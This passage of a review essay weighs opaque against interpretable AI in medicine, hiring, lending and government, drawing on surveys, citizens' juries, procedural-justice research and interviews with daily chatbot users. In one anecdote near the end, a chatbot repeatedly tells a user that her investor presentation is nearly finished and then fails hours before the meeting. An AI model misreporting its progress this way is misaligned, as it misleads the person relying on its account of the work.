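London added that plausible explanations had sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concluded that a careful trial is often more reliable than the theory behind the treatment. He applied the same reasoning to software, arguing that patients may die if doctors choose a less accurate program because they can follow how it works. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is firm evidence of some compensating benefit.

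He did not want hospitals to trust every program that scored well on a test. He thought regulators should approve a system for particular tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Before doctors use it, researchers should compare it with existing care in trials measuring outcomes that matter to patients.

London's discussion of a program for pneumonia patients shows why it matters what task a program is used for. The program predicted deaths accurately, but it rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was because asthmatics with pneumonia usually go straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment keeps more of them alive. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replied that the program was right about the risk of dying under the care patients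 usually received, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needed that care. His reply is sound, but somebody has to notice that the prediction doesn't suit the decision, which is much easier for people who can see how the model treats asthma.

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend software whose reasoning doctors can follow. They accept that the comparison with aspirin defeats any demand to ban opaque systems outright, but they deny that a more accurate program necessarily makes patients healthier. A program helps only if doctors respond well to its output, and experts often reject a program's advice because they find it opaque or have seen it make even minor mistakes. When they wrote, Hatherley and colleagues saw a lack of evidence that even the most accurate systems had benefited patients in practice.

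They also question whether doctors have to choose between accuracy and understanding, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the trade-off a myth. Rudin argues that readable models can do about as well as neural networks on the kind of structured data common in medicine, and sometimes better, because people who can interpret the results can improve the data for the next attempt. They think adding an explanation to an opaque system afterwards is a poorer solution, because such explanations only approximate what the system did. For example, a breast scan with the most influential areas highlighted gives a doctor who disagrees with the program little reason to change her mind.

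Much of this reply also judges medical software by its results. Hatherley and colleagues want doctors to understand the software largely because they expect patients to do better as a result. If trials showed that patients did best when their doctors used an opaque program, that part of the argument would fail. London had asked for trials of much the same kind. Hatherley and colleagues agree that opaque systems could bring substantial benefits, but they object to always putting accuracy first. In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black-box programs that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. When a doctor makes the final decision, the patient can at least ask the doctor about it.

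### What the view depends on

People lose little by not understanding a system when they can see its results, hold someone responsible for bad ones, and leave or replace the system if it keeps failing. Weber's streetcar passenger could do all of this, since he could see whether the car arrived, complain to the company if it didn't, or walk instead. The view that people care about results, not about how things work, is much weaker where any of these conditions is missing.

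People often cannot see results for themselves, even when their lives depend on them. Many once expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. In a trial among people at high risk of lung cancer, researchers gave some of them beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More people in that group developed lung cancer, and more died, than in the comparison group, so the researchers stopped the trial early. They found the danger by comparing the groups. No participant could have discovered it from personal experience, because each knew only whether he or she had fallen ill. Similarly, a rejected loan applicant cannot see whether the bank's software turns away reliable borrowers like her more often than other reliable borrowers.

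Visible results do not help much if nobody has to answer for them. Suppose that a hospital's program misses a tumour. The patient's family can see what happened, but the doctor followed a tool that the hospital had approved, the hospital had bought it because it tested well, and the manufacturer cannot explain why it failed on this scan. Hatherley and colleagues list this difficulty in assigning moral or legal responsibility among the common objections to opaque medical AI. The family can judge the result, but their judgment has no consequences for anyone. A formal model of elections shows how voters can control politicians by judging results alone, but those voters have the power to remove the incumbent.

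Even that may not be enough if people cannot leave the system. During the euro crisis, Greek unemployment peaked at more than a quarter of the workforce. Voters could see how bad the results were, and they changed their government more than once. In July 2015 they rejected their creditors' terms in a referendum, but within weeks their government had accepted another bailout with harsh conditions. Membership in the euro limited what any Greek government could do, because the country had no currency of its own to devalue and its leaders thought that leaving would be ruinous. Scharpf's *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity* treats the crisis as a failure of output legitimacy in the monetary union.

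## What people choose when accuracy and explanation conflict

London thought that doctors should not give up accuracy to get a program they can understand. Several research teams have asked members of the public, who might want something different, to make the same choice.

### Rating explanations and giving them up

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read short descriptions of uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median rating was 4 overall, but 5 for software that reviews parole and 2 for software that organises photographs. People wanted explanations about equally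 whether the system made the decision or only advised a person. In samples that matched the American and British populations in age, sex and ethnicity, the average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68.

Another study varied the stakes and the scarcity of resources, for instance by describing a flu as mild or deadly and the vaccine as plentiful or scarce. Ratings of how much people cared about explanations rose by 0.85 when the stakes were higher and by 0.49 when resources were scarce. The researchers then described systems that were right between 60% and 90% of the time. People cared slightly less about explanations as accuracy rose, but the average rating never fell below 3.72.

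In the earlier studies, participants did not have to give up anything for an explanation. In the last two, they had to move a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The midpoint counted as zero, and negative scores meant a preference for accuracy. The average showed a modest preference for accuracy, at −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a representative sample of 1,344. The published test statistics imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the average was about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference, and many answers must have favoured explanation. High stakes moved the average further towards accuracy, by 0.42 in the smaller study and 0.28 in the larger one. Nussberger and colleagues call the effect in the larger study extremely small.

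When the stakes are high, people ask for more explanation but also give up more of it for accuracy. Both can be true because a rating scale lets someone call accuracy and explanation extremely important, while the slider makes her trade one for the other. If the flu is mild, she may not care much about either. If it is deadly, she cares more about both, but a wrong decision about the vaccine could kill somebody, whereas a correct decision that nobody explains leaves that person alive but confused. Explanation can therefore matter more to her than before, even as her preference for accuracy over explanation grows.

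The instructions said that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, and Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that the word "mistakes" might also have inflated the preference for accuracy. Their definition of explainability mentioned no comparable harm, such as the difficulty of checking an unexplained decision for discrimination. The explainability end of the slider was also unattractive, since few people want a decision that is fully explained but too inaccurate to be useful.

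### Kidneys, jobs and criminal justice

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied people who had much longer to think than the few seconds it can take to answer a slider question. In February 2019, two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each met for five days. Each had 18 members who roughly reflected the population of England. The jurors heard and questioned expert witnesses, discussed four uses of AI in small groups, and voted anonymously for one of three systems in each case.

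| Use | Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors overwhelmingly preferred accuracy in health care, but preferred explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. They seem to have wanted explanations most where the person concerned could use them. In health care, they pointed out that doctors do not normally explain how they diagnosed a stroke, and that without a correct diagnosis there would be nothing to base treatment on. In recruitment, they doubted that there was always one best person for a job, so there was less for a system to be accurate about. They also thought that feedback would help rejected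 applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, some doubted that software could judge at all whether someone would reoffend, and several thought that an explanation would give an offender something to work on.

One group in Coventry compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner needs to know only that she has won, not the order in which the balls came out. That is a good argument for the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient still on the waiting list has more reason to ask why. One juror worried that the data would favour people who were already fairly healthy.

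The sample of 36 jurors was small, and they did not all agree. For recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. Van der Veer and colleagues also note that the juries heard different kinds of witnesses. Those for the health cases included a support worker from a stroke charity and a patient waiting for a kidney, whose life might depend on an accurate match. Those for the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff. The jurors therefore did not hear from anyone who had been rejected for a job by an automated system.

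A larger and more recent experiment also found a difference between fields. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people, most of them British, to choose a system on behalf of an organisation. The options were 75% accurate and fully transparent, 85% accurate and partly transparent, or 95% accurate and not transparent at all. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high for diagnosing an eye disease as for hiring or credit scoring, and 1.67 times as high as for criminal justice.

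Overall, though, these participants favoured neither accuracy nor transparency. On a scale from 1 for the most transparent system to 3 for the most accurate, the average choice was 1.99, and the spread of answers implies that about a third chose each system. They may have been more willing to give up accuracy than Nussberger's participants because even the least accurate system was right three times out of four. The wording seems a less likely reason. Hunsicker and colleagues gave some people each system's accuracy rate and others its error rate, and this made no significant difference to their choices. People who generally trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy, and people who enjoy exploring how technology works tended to choose transparency.

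### People who decide about others

The participants in Hunsicker's experiment gained nothing from either choice, but real lenders and employers can benefit from opacity. Nussberger and colleagues mention officials whose Covid-19 vaccine plan put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

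In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested how such interests affect demand for explanations. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and helped decide how to allocate real $10,000 loans. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, each participant compared two unemployed borrowers, one the AI had classed as low risk and one it had classed as high risk. Participants could choose to see the AI's prediction and, in many versions of the experiment, an explanation of it. About 80% wanted the prediction, but only about 45% wanted the explanation.

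Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the borrower repaid. According to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. They avoided it especially when they knew it might involve race and gender. The difference almost vanished when the researchers replaced race and gender with arbitrary details. In *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) planned to use whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even as an arbitrary detail.

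These participants avoided finding out that the recommendation most likely to earn them a bonus also penalised a borrower for being female or not white, though they did not object to explanations in general. Their ignorance affected the borrowers, because participants who learned that race and gender had raised the predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally.

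Other participants could cut the bonus of a loan officer who had followed a biased recommendation. Altiorem reports that they imposed penalties 51% higher on officers who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part. The difference shows that participants disapproved of avoiding the explanation. It is weaker evidence that they would make a sacrifice to punish it, since Chan planned to charge them only one cent for each dollar they took away.

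Chan's results complicate the outcome view because the loan officers cared about repayment, while the borrowers cared about getting a loan. If the people who run a system show little interest in explanations, that is almost no evidence that the people it judges could do without them. However, self-interest explains only part of the avoidance. More than half of the participants who could have seen an explanation declined it, and the difference between the two bonus schemes was less than nine points. Many may have wanted to save effort.

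People may also fail to see how an explanation could be useful. In a second experiment, participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment had caused a borrower's high-risk rating. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the rating if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers took them through this reasoning. Nussberger's participants had no such help when they used the slider, so some may have given up explanations without considering how they could use them.

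### People whom the system judges

The 2021 and 2022 studies asked members of the public about systems that would mostly be used to judge other people. Two newer studies recruited people with more at stake.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of hiring systems and asked which they would prefer to be evaluated by. Each person made eight choices. The researchers varied six features independently, so they could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a system:

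| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A person makes the final decision instead of the AI alone | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can have a person review the decision | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
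| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers cared a great deal about accuracy, but not only about accuracy. On these figures, an explanation affected their choices about as much as nine fewer wrongful rejections per hundred qualified applicants. This compares average effects, so a typical applicant might not accept exactly that trade. The results also give limited support to the idea that people miss understanding most. Having a person decide and a large cut in errors each mattered about twice as much as an explanation, and the chance to appeal mattered somewhat more than an explanation.

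Wang and colleagues found that how much people valued an appeal or an explanation hardly changed when a system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants rather than 10%. If people valued these features only for correcting mistakes, they should have valued an appeal more in the less accurate system. The result fits Nussberger's finding that people still want explanations from accurate systems. Wang and colleagues think applicants may value fair procedures partly for their own sake, for instance as a sign of respect. Interviewees in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) also said that explanations could show respect and build goodwill, as well as help people detect errors and expose discrimination.

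There are other possible reasons. Applicants may have doubted that a company whose system made many mistakes would run a good appeal process. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer mistakes than stated. Because even the best system on offer made mistakes, the experiment cannot show whether people would still want to be able to appeal if the system made none.

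Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, compared how people who do and do not receive welfare benefits weigh speed against accuracy. They did not vary whether the system gave explanations. In their first two studies, 987 Americans and 1,462 Britons considered AI programs that would handle claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more of them. Participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, people who answered for themselves would accept a wrongful rejection rate 2.4 percentage points higher for each week saved in the American study, and 5 points higher in the British one.

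Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Among those who answered for themselves, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants do not recognise.

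The researchers also asked each group to answer as if they belonged to the other. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the American study. In Britain they overestimated it by 4.2 points, even though they earned three pence for every guess within five points of the claimants' average. British claimants guessed non-claimants' willingness almost exactly. The researchers found no credible evidence that knowing a claimant, or having previously claimed another benefit, helped non-claimants guess better.

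The gaps are small on a 100-point scale, and claimants may differ from other people in income or in their earlier dealings with government. But if non-claimants cannot predict claimants' answers even when offered money to do so, a survey of the general public is a poor guide to what the people most affected want. This also weakens one of Nussberger's exploratory findings, that people valued explanations equally whether they took the perspective of a patient or of the person responsible for the decision, because they were only imagining being patients.

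The two newer studies found different effects of offering appeals. In the British welfare study, some participants read that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but it did not make them more willing to accept the AI. Wang's job seekers gave appeals considerable weight. The difference may arise because features stand out more when people can compare them. A job seeker often saw an appeal listed under one system and missing from the other, while a participant in the welfare study read either about AI programs that all had an appeal or about programs whose descriptions never mentioned one. Nussberger and colleagues similarly found that high stakes affected people's choices less when each person saw only one level of risk. Wang's figures may therefore overstate how much applicants would think about appeals or explanations when they face a single employer's system.

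### What a choice can reveal about feeling superfluous

These experiments count against the strongest form of the superfluity view, which holds that people cannot bear to let a system they do not understand decide something important. After questioning experts and discussing the case in small groups, 31 of 36 jurors wanted the unexplained system to diagnose strokes. But the outcome view also holds that people lose little by not understanding, and such choices cannot establish that. A patient may choose the more accurate program because she thinks a better diagnosis is worth feeling like a spectator at her own treatment. None of these studies measured whether people felt needed.

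The researchers also asked participants which system they wanted, while people under automated systems often have no say. The jurors questioned experts and received £500 for their week's work. A real job applicant usually finds out which software will judge her only after the employer has bought it, if she finds out at all. She might resent not being asked even if she would have chosen the same software. The experiments also dealt with one decision at a time, and someone who would happily accept an unexplained diagnosis might feel differently if decisions about her job, her loan and her benefits were unexplained too.

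People can use a system without accepting it. Wang and colleagues asked their job seekers to rate, on a five-point scale, how legitimate AI hiring was and how likely they were to apply to employers that use it. Legitimacy averaged 2.85 and intention to apply averaged 3.24. About 8% of the sample doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. An employer who judged satisfaction by the number of applications would count these people as satisfied.

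## Whether automated government makes citizens feel they have lost control

A job seeker who distrusts AI hiring may find an employer that doesn't use it, but citizens have to live with whatever system their government adopts. In a survey experiment on how they might feel about this, researchers asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine AI processing tax returns, deciding welfare claims or rating defendants seeking bail.

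### Handing decisions to a machine

The experiment rests on principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study what happens when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who knows more about it. A homeowner who hires a builder, for example, benefits from his skill but cannot easily tell whether he is cutting corners. She stays in charge only if she can inspect his work, make him fix his mistakes, and replace him. Citizens delegate to a government in much the same way, and a government that hands decisions to AI adds another agent to the chain.

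AI could weaken each of the homeowner's safeguards. Citizens and officials cannot assess a decision if they cannot follow how the system reached it. They cannot take the task back if the government has dismissed the staff who knew how to do it. And they cannot effectively challenge a decision if an overworked official approves whatever the system proposes and the same system decides the first appeal. These problems can occur separately. For example, a tax office could publish every rule in its software and still have nobody left who could do the work by hand.

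The researchers feared what they call "failure through success", in which AI makes public services faster, citizens approve, and the government uses more of it. Citizens would then notice the problems and trust the government less than before.

### Trust rose while felt control fell

The researchers recruited 1,201 people from an online panel, chosen to resemble the UK population in sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three descriptions in random order, one each on tax, welfare and bail. Each description had five versions, and each person saw one at random. In one version, people did the work slowly or inconsistently. In another, AI made the service faster and more consistent or accurate. The other three repeated these benefits and added a paragraph about one of the risks.

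After each description, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with two statements about control: that in this country "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". Two more statements measured trust: that the government always acts in its citizens' best interests, and that it makes quick and good decisions.

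| What people read | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI improves the service | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, but nobody can assess the AI's decisions | 2.66 | 5.43 |
| The same, but the government can no longer do without the AI | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| The same, but people can hardly challenge the AI's decisions | 2.76 | 5.36 |

In the second row, people who read only about AI's benefits trusted the government more, but they also felt more strongly that they had lost control. The change in felt control was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the text had not mentioned secrecy, dependence or trouble with appeals. Handing the work to a machine may therefore be enough to cause some of the feeling of lost control that people blame on opacity.

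The bail version supports this reading. Participants read that AI had made bail decisions more uniform, "enhancing fairness and transparency", yet the feeling of lost control rose by 0.43 points. It rose by 0.35 in the tax version and by 0.23 in the welfare version, though the welfare increase could be due to chance.

Neither view fully explains the result. The outcome view correctly predicts that people will trust a government more when it works better, which is roughly what Scharpf meant by output legitimacy. But the same people felt less in control, and a government that asked only whether they were satisfied would miss this. The superfluity view correctly predicts that people will feel less in control, but it attributes this to their failure to understand the technology. Here, the feeling began before anyone had told them the technology was hard to understand.

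Readers who were told only about AI's benefits may still have guessed that it was opaque. In a pilot study, the researchers asked 301 other people what they inferred from the same texts. Those who had read only about the benefits agreed more strongly that it is difficult to scrutinise how the government reaches its decisions (by 0.36 points) and that the government could no longer function effectively without AI (by 0.81 points). Their belief that they could challenge an unfair decision did not clearly change. So some readers did assume that the AI was opaque, but they seem to have inferred more readily that the government would come to depend on it.

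### How much the warnings explain

The three warnings had much larger effects, of nearly a standard deviation, but the researchers worded them so strongly that these effects are harder to interpret. In the tax version, they wrote in the paragraph on appeals that an "anonymous machine" now made the most important decisions, and called the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". They then asked people whether "anonymous forces" controlled their lives, so the increase in agreement is unsurprising.

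The paragraph on opacity described a system that nobody could follow, but it also said that the manufacturer refused to disclose the rules, supposedly to protect trade secrets, and that critics suspected the AI of going easy on wealthy taxpayers. People may have reacted to the secrecy or the suspected favouritism more than to the difficulty of understanding the system.

Each warning also made people worry about the other risks. In the pilot study, the paragraph on appeals raised people's belief that the government was hard to scrutinise by 0.92 points, almost as much as the paragraph on opacity did (1.00). This may be why the three warnings had such similar effects on felt control. It also means the experiment cannot show whether opacity matters more than dependence or the lack of an appeal.

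No participants read about human officials who refused to give reasons or ignored appeals. Including that scenario would have shown how much of the reaction was to AI and how much was to bad administration of any kind. People who read about the human service already scored slightly above the midpoint on lost control, so many of them felt that way even without AI. The rise in trust also has a simple explanation. People had just read that AI speeds up decisions when they rated whether the government makes quick ones.

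All the descriptions were hypothetical, and someone who actually gets a tax refund in a week may never think about what processed it. The researchers argue that their warnings simulate a future in which the public knows more about AI's problems. That is reasonable if governments dismiss their experts and let the appeals process deteriorate, but citizens would have fewer problems to learn about if their government kept its experts and maintained the appeals process.

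People in other countries may also react differently. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Thai study in which trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government itself, and a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust or their support for the policy. Their existing privacy concerns and their trust in government or AI were better predictors. The Belgian result does not contradict the British one, because the British warnings described specific failures. But together they suggest that governments will find it easier to alarm people about AI than to reassure them.

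### Why people want a hearing

None of the British participants learned the outcome of their own tax return or welfare claim. Psychologists who work on procedural fairness have studied for decades how people feel once they know the outcome.

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this research in the 1970s. They distinguished decision control, the power to shape the final result of a dispute, from process control, the power to influence what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. Two neighbours who bargain over a fence have both. If they go to a court where each side presents its own case, they give up decision control but keep process control. If they submit to an official who investigates and rules alone, they give up both.

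Thibaut and Walker described procedures for settling disputes to American students without using words like "judge" or "lawyer", and a strong majority thought the fairest was the one in which each side presented its case. MacCoun (2005) reports in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* that later researchers found the same in European countries whose courts work differently, while people in Asian countries tended to divide their support between this procedure and mediation. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued a hearing because it improved their chances of a good result.

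That explanation has held up less well than the finding. In a later experiment, 119 students believed they were in a dispute with other students. They thought a procedure was fairer when they could influence what the hearing covered, whether or not its decision was binding. Real litigants also seem to want more than a good result. In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending smaller car accident cases to a quick, informal arbitration hearing. The cases took longer to finish because people who would have settled privately chose the hearing instead, and the share of private settlements fell from 92% to 45%. Both plaintiffs and defendants said that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or keeping costs down.

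The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind proposed a different reason, that people judge their standing in the community by how officials treat them. Being heard patiently rather than rudely dismissed shows them that they count. If Tyler and Lind are right, procedure directly affects whether people feel relevant. A welfare claimant who is refused by a machine and can't speak to anyone may conclude that nobody thought her worth an official's time. She could think so even if she understood the software perfectly, and talking to an official who listened might keep her from thinking so even if she didn't understand the software at all.

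Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* extended the argument from people's feelings to their behavior. His team telephoned 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts were fair were more likely to report obeying the law in the second interview, and this link was stronger than the one between earlier obedience and later opinions. Tyler concluded that people obey mainly because they think the law is legitimate, and much less because they fear punishment.

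The evidence on behaviour is weaker than the evidence on attitudes. MacCoun describes a later study, by Tyler and Yuen Huo, of Californians who had dealt with the police or courts. Fair treatment and trust in the officials' motives were far better than the fairness of the result at predicting whether people willingly accepted a decision. All three only weakly predicted whether people actually complied, perhaps because people often comply with the police whatever they think of them. Likewise, a citizen who obeys an automated tax office may respect it no more than one who complains.

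How people are treated seems to matter more when they can choose how to respond. Lind and his colleagues surveyed 996 workers who had been fired or laid off. How the employer had treated them at the end was a better predictor of whether they filed a claim than how much money they could expect to win. Some of these workers went to court, whereas the superfluity view would suggest that people who feel disregarded give up or revolt.

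### Procedure matters most when the result is bad

*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) provides the most useful finding for the dispute between the two views. It reviews research on how procedures and results together affect people's reactions, covering 45 separate samples. Some of the studies were laboratory experiments, and others followed people through arbitration hearings, pay freezes or layoffs. Usually, a fair procedure made a large difference to people who got a bad result and much less difference to people who got a good one. A bad result upset people most when they thought the procedure was unfair.

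In one of the experiments, by the psychologist Jerald Greenberg, people did a clerical task and then had a chance to steal money. Some were paid fairly for the task and others were not. Greenberg also varied whether he used a valid method to measure their performance, and how considerately the experimenter treated them. People stole the most when both their pay and their treatment were unfair.

*Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (1994) found the same pattern among people who had lost their jobs, colleagues who had kept theirs, and employees who knew they would soon have to leave. Among people who thought the procedure was unfair, those who saw the consequences as worse reacted more negatively, but there was no such relation among people who thought it was relatively fair.

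Suppose two people apply to a welfare office that uses an opaque program. The program approves one claim within a day, and that claimant has little reason to ask how it works, so the outcome view is roughly right for her. The program refuses the other claim without giving a reason, and nobody at the office will discuss it. The second claimant has lost the money and has also learned that she has no say, much as the superfluity view predicts. A survey of all applicants could show that most were content with the system just because it had approved most claims. A legal right to an explanation would do most for the people whose claims the program refused.

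The pattern also helps explain why the stroke patients' program won so many votes in the citizens' juries. The jurors were choosing a system before it had decided anything about them. In a study by Tyler, Huo and Lind that MacCoun describes, people who did not yet know their result preferred the procedure that seemed likely to get them the best result. Once they knew it, they judged the procedure by how it had treated them. Someone may therefore sincerely choose an accurate, unexplained system and still resent it after it rejects her. The job seekers valued an appeal about equally whether a hiring system made many mistakes or few. This does not contradict Brockner and Wiesenfeld, because no system had rejected the job seekers yet either.

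Procedure can matter to people even when results are good, because they often cannot tell whether a result is good. A borrower may not know how her interest rate compares with those of similar borrowers. Lind and Kees van den Bos found in experiments that people rely more on the fairness of a procedure when they don't know how others have fared. An opaque system that hides such comparisons may therefore make people care more about how it treats them, even when it gives them good results.

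The reconciliation is only partial, because Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed studies of fairness, and an explanation is just one of the things that make a procedure seem fair, along with consistency, the absence of self-interest and the chance to correct mistakes. They also did not calculate an average effect, because the studies measured such different reactions, so their review shows how common the pattern is but not how large. The pattern does seem to be reliable, and Brockner calls it "quite robust" in a later paper, *High procedural fairness*.

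The pattern tended to reverse when researchers measured what people thought of themselves rather than of the decision or the organisation. The result then mattered more when the procedure was fair, perhaps because an unfair procedure gives people something other than themselves to blame for a bad result. A man turned down for a job by an opaque program can tell himself that the program is stupid. If a careful panel interviews him, listens to everything he has to say and explains exactly why he is not good enough, he has no such excuse. He may accept the decision more readily but feel less useful than before. Explanations could therefore make automated decisions more acceptable without helping people who feel unneeded, and could even make them feel worse.

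### A vote that everyone lost

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether people would accept a decision they opposed if they could see why others supported it. They recruited 181 people in the United States, balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly prioritising domestic applicants over foreign ones. After each vote, the researchers told them the decision had gone against them, an outcome arranged in advance because people examine a procedure most closely when they lose.

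About half of the participants saw a map of other people's predicted views before learning the result. They had to explore the profiles of three people, one who probably opposed the proposal, one in the middle and one who probably supported it. In each profile, they could read about the person's life and hear recordings of the person describing relevant experiences. Separately, an AI had interviewed about half of the participants by voice for around 45 minutes about their own lives and opinions.

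Among people who had not been interviewed, those who saw the map trusted the process more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood the decisions better (by 0.77). They also said they were more willing to abide by the decisions, but that effect was about half as large and less certain. The map did not measurably change their opinions on the proposals. One participant who heard a recording said that knowing someone's background "helped me understand why they feel that way, but I still disagree".

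The map explained the decision by showing people's reasons and how many people seemed to hold each view, without requiring participants to learn how the AI had predicted those views. This suggests that people can accept a decision more readily when they know the reasons behind it, even if they do not understand the technology. The comparison somewhat favors the map, though, because the other participants saw little more than an announcement that they had lost. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review implies that the map would matter less to winners, but the experiment could not test this because every participant lost.

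The interview made people feel 0.51 standard deviations more heard, but it also seemed to cancel most of the map's benefit. The map raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so took losing harder. Speaking also made people more upset in Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's experiment. Giving people a voice raises their expectations, so a government that collects citizens' views through an AI interviewer may disappoint them more than one that doesn't ask for their views.

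The larger problem is that the participants had no control at all. The researchers had fixed every result and chosen the profiles on the map to match, so supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. People who saw the map still trusted the process more, and may also have felt more strongly that their input mattered. The experiment required this deception, but a government or company could use the same deception to make people content with decisions it had already made.

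MacCoun gives a real example of how easily this can work. The lawyers at a settlement conference had agreed on terms without the plaintiff, but her lawyer warned that she might refuse them because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement. She may have been glad of the chance to speak, and the terms may have been good, but nothing she said could have changed them.

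To detect such cases, MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with what actually determines its results.

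## Why many daily users of AI report more agency, not less

The British participants who read about AI in tax offices and courts felt less in control, even when they had read only about its benefits. People who use chatbots every day often report feeling more capable and more in control of their own lives, even though the developers themselves cannot fully understand these systems.

### Fifty-one people and their chatbots

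For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Ian Beacock and eight colleagues studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore from April to June 2025. The main participants all used a chatbot daily, usually ChatGPT. They first recorded short videos about three experiences with AI that they found noteworthy. The researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, and many participants went through their recent chats with the interviewer. In 12 cases a friend or relative joined a further interview, which sometimes revealed differences between what participants said about their habits and what the friend or relative had seen. Later the researchers called 12 participants again to try out their early conclusions on them.

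What participants reported most often was a stronger sense of agency, which they attributed to using AI over time. Beacock and colleagues sorted these gains into five kinds:

| Kind of agency | What people felt better able to do | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete particular tasks | Identifying a part of a broken door from a photograph |
| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Organising one's thoughts by discussing philosophy |
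| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Calming down enough to judge a situation |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Planning for an interview by comparing personality profiles |
| Structural | Deal with institutions and complex systems | Learning enough about autism to question a son's clinicians |

Rhonda, an American business owner in her thirties, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, and the failure mattered little compared with what she felt she had gained. She credited AI with helping her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and felt that it had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

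Beacock and colleagues conclude that people like Rhonda decide whether to keep using a chatbot based more on what it does for their sense of themselves than on how reliable it is. This goes against the superfluity view, since Rhonda feels bigger for using a technology she does not understand. It fits the outcome view better, but only loosely, because much of what she counted as a good result was a feeling about her own potential, which is harder to check than a presentation.

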